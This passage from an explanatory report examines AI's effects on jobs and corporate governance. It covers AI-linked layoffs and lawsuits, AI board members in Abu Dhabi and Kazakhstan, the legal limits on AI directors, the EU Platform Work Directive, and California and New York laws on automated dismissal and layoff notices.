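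Those layoffs led to a lawsuit in California. The plaintiffs claim that Meta used AI tools and data on employees' activity to choose whom to dismiss (The Irish Times, *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs*, 2026). They say the tools scored their productivity while they were on legally protected leave, when they would have produced little. In July a judge declined to block the layoffs while the case continued, but saw "serious questions" in it (Sellers, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, 2026). The claims were still unproven at that point.

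Unions can bargain over layoffs in a way that individuals can't. A firm could manage if one of its 40 engineers threatened to leave, but if all 40 did, F may be close to zero. At Microsoft, the Communications Workers of America had already organised staff at several video game studios. Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reports that the union accused the company of including more than 400 of these workers in mass layoffs without negotiating, and asked the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour disputes, to intervene. The accusation is about Microsoft's alleged failure to negotiate, so it is weak evidence of a dispute over AI. But it shows that even an organised workforce may learn of a layoff too late to bargain over it.

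Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* reports that more technology workers are forming and joining unions. A union could win better pay, longer notice or control over recordings, but according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), even a perfect agreement would not account for the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs. Most of that loss falls on companies other than their former employer. The paper argues that a firm and its own workers therefore have no reason to take it into account, and that there are too many firms for all of them to strike a deal with one another.

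### More power at the top, or more people leaving

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect very capable AI to concentrate power because it would let headquarters collect what local managers know and process far more information than any human executive could. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions.

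Their model gives a rough idea of how useful central control has to be. Let α be the share of a manager's contribution that the manager could achieve alone, and λ the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies that contribution. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If a café manager could achieve half as much alone, coordination would have to multiply their contribution by more than 2.5 to meet this condition. If the manager could achieve nothing alone, any gain would be enough. This assumes that headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. Goldfarb, replying to their paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI could centralise power by making this knowledge available to headquarters.

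The opposing view is that AI makes the same people less dependent on an employer. A senior engineer who once needed a team of ten to build a product may now need only AI agents and a friend who can sell. In the third row of the pay table, where V is 400 and F is 100, raising the engineer's outside option from 150 to 250 raises pay from 225 to 275. If the outside option exceeds 300, the firm would do better to let the engineer go than to match it.

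The tiny start-ups in Carta's data show that founding a company is an option, and Carta's pay figures suggest that some employers have to compete with it. Among engineers who specialise in AI, the median first grant of shares rose by 31 per cent between January 2024 and February 2026, while the median salary rose by 9.1 per cent. An engineer who could found a company might well insist on owning part of the one they join. But investors' enthusiasm for AI could also explain the larger grants, and very low turnover in early 2026 is evidence against a rush of employees leaving to start firms.

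Starting a company is also less attractive than its average return suggests. A one-in-ten chance of $3 million is worth $300,000 on average, but most people with a mortgage would rather have a salary of $225,000. And if AI lets one engineer build a product cheaply, everyone else with the same idea can do so too. The number of new iPhone apps has risen much faster than their use.

The two views apply to different people. An engineer valued for general skill and personal relationships with customers can take both to a new firm. A middle manager at Block who knows how its teams work together can't take the teams along, and no manager or engineer can take Block's payment records. AI gives a junior engineer the tools to start a company, but not the experience to notice when an agent has made a dangerous mistake or the contacts to find a first customer.

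## What the law lets an AI manager or director do

The law restricts AI most at the top of a company. In the United States, directors must be people, although an engineer who founds a company can give almost all of its work to AI agents. Below the board, some laws require a person to make or check a decision to dismiss someone, but hardly any stop a company from giving an engineer's or a middle manager's work to software.

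### Directors have to be people

Delaware is the legal home of most large US companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. British law is slightly looser, allowing one company to be a director of another as long as at least one director is a natural person.

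The statute's phrase "under the direction of" leaves boards plenty of room to use software, and the statute sets no minimum number of decisions that people must make themselves. Boards usually meet only a few times a year and leave executives to run the company. A Delaware board could probably let an AI system set prices, draft the strategy and approve spending up to a limit, provided the directors chose the system, watched its results and could take those powers back.

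The rules for officers, such as the president or chief executive, vary by state. Nevada requires officers to be natural persons, so Skyfall's Steve could not be president of a Nevada company. California's code only requires that an officer be a "person", which includes companies as well as natural persons, and it lets one person hold several offices. An article on the legal site JD Supra suggests that this wording may leave room for a "President AI". The argument is weak because US law doesn't currently treat an AI system as a person of any kind. The question also matters little in practice, since a company can give a human the title and let the AI do the work.

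### AI at board meetings in Abu Dhabi and Kazakhstan

In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as an observer. IHC (2024) said the system would supply data analysis and risk assessments. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial intelligence board observer appointed by International Holding board of directors* states that the position carries no vote. A second version attended the meeting on first-quarter 2025 results and gave the board strategic recommendations, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* (2025). Delaware law would not prevent this, because an observer without a vote is not a director.

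Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and introduced an AI system called SKAI as an independent director with voting rights, according to its *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI analyses the fund's rules and its board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. It first took part in a meeting that reviewed the fund's results for nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

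Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. SKAI's vote gives it power only if that vote sometimes changes the result, which can't happen on a board that always agrees. The fund could answer the question by publishing how often SKAI has voted against the majority and how often its vote was decisive. It is unclear whether a court would uphold a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote. The state owns the fund, so no outside shareholder is likely to bring a case that would test this.

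### Who is liable when a board relies on AI

Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on certain sources, even if the information turns out to be wrong. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) lists these sources as the company's records and the reports of its officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. An AI system is not one of these people, though a director might argue that its stored output is a company record. It would be safer to have the finance chief check an AI forecast and present it as the finance department's own. Boards therefore have a legal reason to keep a human executive between themselves and the AI.

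California's narrower list covers officers and employees, professional advisers such as lawyers and accountants, and board committees. Another article on JD Supra discusses whether an AI-produced report can qualify.

Directors who lose this protection may still avoid liability, because US courts generally leave a business decision alone if the directors acted in good faith, informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest. Suppose a board pays $2 billion for a rival because an AI system valued it at $3 billion, and the rival turns out to be worth $500 million. If nobody checked the valuation, shareholders might be able to show that the board was grossly careless. If the directors questioned the valuation and had advisers test it, they would probably owe nothing, and the shareholders would bear the loss.

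Outsiders harmed by an AI's decision would normally sue the company, which may try to recover the money from the AI's supplier. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, who says that courts are letting claims against suppliers proceed, as in a case against the software company Workday, but that this does not free the employer from responsibility.

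### Proposals for AI directors and companies without people

The usual reason for requiring human directors is that they have money and a reputation to lose, and a court can order them to pay damages or ban them from office. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that the justifications for the rule fail and that companies should be free to appoint AI directors. A company could set aside $10 million to compensate anyone its AI director harmed. That would help the victims, but it would encourage care only if the people who chose or built the system stood to lose the money. Insurance already weakens the threat of damages for human directors similarly.

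Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers a future in which AI systems are legal persons and could serve as directors, officers or managers. Companies have long been legal persons, so Rhee sees nothing in the concept that rules out AI. But he thinks such a future is desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool. The experiments with AI shopkeepers and chief executives have not tested this, because none compared an AI in charge with a human manager using the same AI.

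The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has suggested that US law might already allow a limited liability company with no human members, as the owners of such a company are called. This kind of company needs no board. One person could form it, bind it by contract to follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for about three months, so the plan depends on getting around that rule. If it worked, anyone the company harmed could claim only what the company owned.

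### Platform workers in the European Union

People who work through apps are by far the largest group managed by software. The European Union has about 43 million of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign these workers tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. Much of this software is simpler than the agents at Andon Market, but it has far more power over people's income.

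The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and limits what platforms may monitor. For example, platforms may not collect data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and have a person review them.

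The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to supervise the software, with the training and authority to overrule automated decisions, and forbids platforms from punishing them for doing so. Many platforms never had a layer of human managers, so this rule may create some management jobs.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but 23 of the 27 missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four that met it as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Germany had not even published a draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). A directive requires governments to pass laws that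 achieve its aims, so until Germany does, a courier there generally can't use it against a private platform.

It also does not cover most engineers. A freelance programmer who gets jobs through a platform may be covered, but a programmer employed by a bank is not, even if the bank uses the same software to rank its staff. Germany does not plan to extend it beyond platform work. EU data-protection law gives ordinary employees some protection, with exceptions, against serious decisions made solely by software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for rules on algorithmic management that would cover all workers and require humans to make decisions such as dismissal. The request did not itself change workers' rights, because only the European Commission can propose such a law.

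### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 7, did cover ordinary employees. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire anyone, and from using them to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have required employers to tell employees and job applicants in writing when they used such systems.

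Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He objected that it imposed "overly broad restrictions" and did not directly address misuse, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. He also objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "the most innocuous tools", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"* (2025). An employer might have had to send notices about ordinary scheduling software.

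Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a narrower version in February 2026. Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 947 on 30 September, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which an employer's duties depend on how much it relied on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

| Reliance on the software | What the employer must do |
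|---|---|
| One factor among several, and not the main one | No review or notice |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the result, notify the employee in writing, and describe the employee's data on request |
| Sole | Forbidden |

If the reviewer finds the software's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer is not allowed to use it. Andon Labs, which dismissed a shop employee on an AI manager's recommendation, would probably have had to check that recommendation against other evidence and tell the employee how much it had relied on AI.

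The law does not define "primarily", so employers have a reason to describe the software as only one factor. To discourage this, the law requires an employer to prove its case once someone shows that it used an automated system. But that clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination, so an employer could argue that it does not have to prove anything about an ordinary dismissal.

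Enforcement is also weaker than McNerney first proposed. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reports that earlier versions let workers sue for damages and obtain a year of their own data. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and workers get only a description instead of the data. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, a company that dismissed 1,000 people without the required review would owe $500,000. If each job cost $200,000 a year, that would be about 0.25 per cent of a year's savings. A court could add punitive damages, which may worry employers more than the penalty.

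The narrower wording addressed some of Newsom's objections, but politics probably helped too. Unions had told Newsom, who may run for president, that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support, and he signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The software industry group BSA had objected that SB 947 would add another set of rules to those already governing automated decisions about employees.

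### Layoff notices that mention AI

These laws leave the decision to abolish a job to the company. US law mostly requires large employers to give notice, typically 60 days before a mass layoff. In the EU, employers planning collective redundancies must also consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid or reduce them. The representatives can delay a layoff and win concessions, but the duty to consult generally doesn't give them a veto. These duties apply whether the reason for the layoff is AI or a fall in sales.

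New York has tried to measure how often AI is a reason for layoffs. Since March 2025, its layoff form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and those that tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review (2026) reports that after a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box.

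If AI had contributed to only 1 layoff in 100, there would be a 20 per cent chance that none of 160 layoff notices involved AI (0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20). At 1 in 20, the chance would be less than 1 in 3,000. So either AI contributed to very few of these layoffs or some employers did not report it.

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public. Giella cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which attributes 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. The periods overlap only partly, and a few very large employers could account for many of the cuts. Still, the contrast suggests employers change their explanation to suit the audience. Unlike an announcement to investors, ticking a box on a government form brings no benefit and may attract regulators and lawyers.

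California will require more detail under Senate Bill 951, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer's notice must give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost to automation, the tasks that AI will take over, and the type of AI. The state will publish a summary every quarter. If employers report honestly, researchers could directly compare job losses among engineers and managers, which Amazon's and Block's announcements do not allow.

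Employers can still avoid the question by deciding that AI's role was not "substantial". The law also leaves the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). A layoff counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that employs 75 or more. A company could therefore dismiss 45 people at one site every five weeks, more than 400 in a year, without ever having to file a notice under the state law.

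New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, whether or not they lay anyone off, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

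### A human signature and a human decision

The title of *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, sums up the Californian rule. But a person can approve a dismissal without deciding anything. A reviewer who has to approve 40 dismissals in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to talk to the employee.

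SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. Suppose software gives an engineer a low score for closing few tasks, and the engineer was on medical leave for half the period. A reviewer who looks up the number of tasks will find it correct and may approve the dismissal. Asking the engineer's manager would quickly reveal the mistake, but the engineer may no longer have a manager. The law permits the reviewer to consult managers, colleagues and personnel files, but does not require any of these.

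Reviewers may also find it safer to agree with the software. A reviewer who overrules it and keeps an employee who later performs badly may get the blame, while one who approves a bad recommendation can point to the software. This is why the EU directive's protection for people who overrule automated decisions is valuable. California protects employees who report violations of SB 947 but has no specific rule for reviewers.

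A record of how often reviewers disagree with the software is useful but can mislead. If a reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may have made only 10 mistakes, all of which the reviewer caught, or it may have made 100, of which the reviewer missed at least 90. An employer could test the reviewer by adding 20 invented cases with known errors, such as the case of the engineer on leave. A reviewer who approves 18 of them is barely checking the recommendations.

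Directors who approve every proposal from an AI system are still legally making human decisions, provided they inform themselves and act in good faith. But they are only actually deciding if they could recognise a bad proposal and would reject it.

### Which jobs the law protects

These rules do more to keep a human involved than to protect jobs. An owner who wanted AI to run a company could pay one person to sit on the board and approve the AI's proposals. Few people would risk a lawsuit for a small fee, but paying that person would probably still cost far less than a team of executives.

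The rules on dismissal reserve even less management work for people. If a company dismisses 100 people a year and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 200 hours, about a tenth of one full-time job. A lawyer or someone in human resources could do them. The law does not require the reviewer to be the employee's manager, or the employee to have a manager. Block could therefore replace its middle managers with its world model and still comply.

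An engineer gets a fairer hearing if software flags them for poor performance, but no protection if the company eliminates their job because it decides that AI agents can do the work. SB 947 would not apply to the decision to employ fewer engineers. It might apply if software then chose which engineers had to leave, since its text covers terminations without limiting them to misconduct.

The rules make it slightly more attractive to stop hiring than to dismiss people, because nobody has to review or give notice of a job that a company never fills. The difference in cost is small compared with an engineer's salary, so it probably explains little of the fall in junior hiring. But these laws do the least for young people looking for a first job, who seem to have lost the most so far.

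An earlier version of California's SB 951 would have required employers to give notice when AI led them to stop hiring for a kind of job, according to GovBuddy's summary. The final law only requires a state report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, and the report may recommend such a notice.
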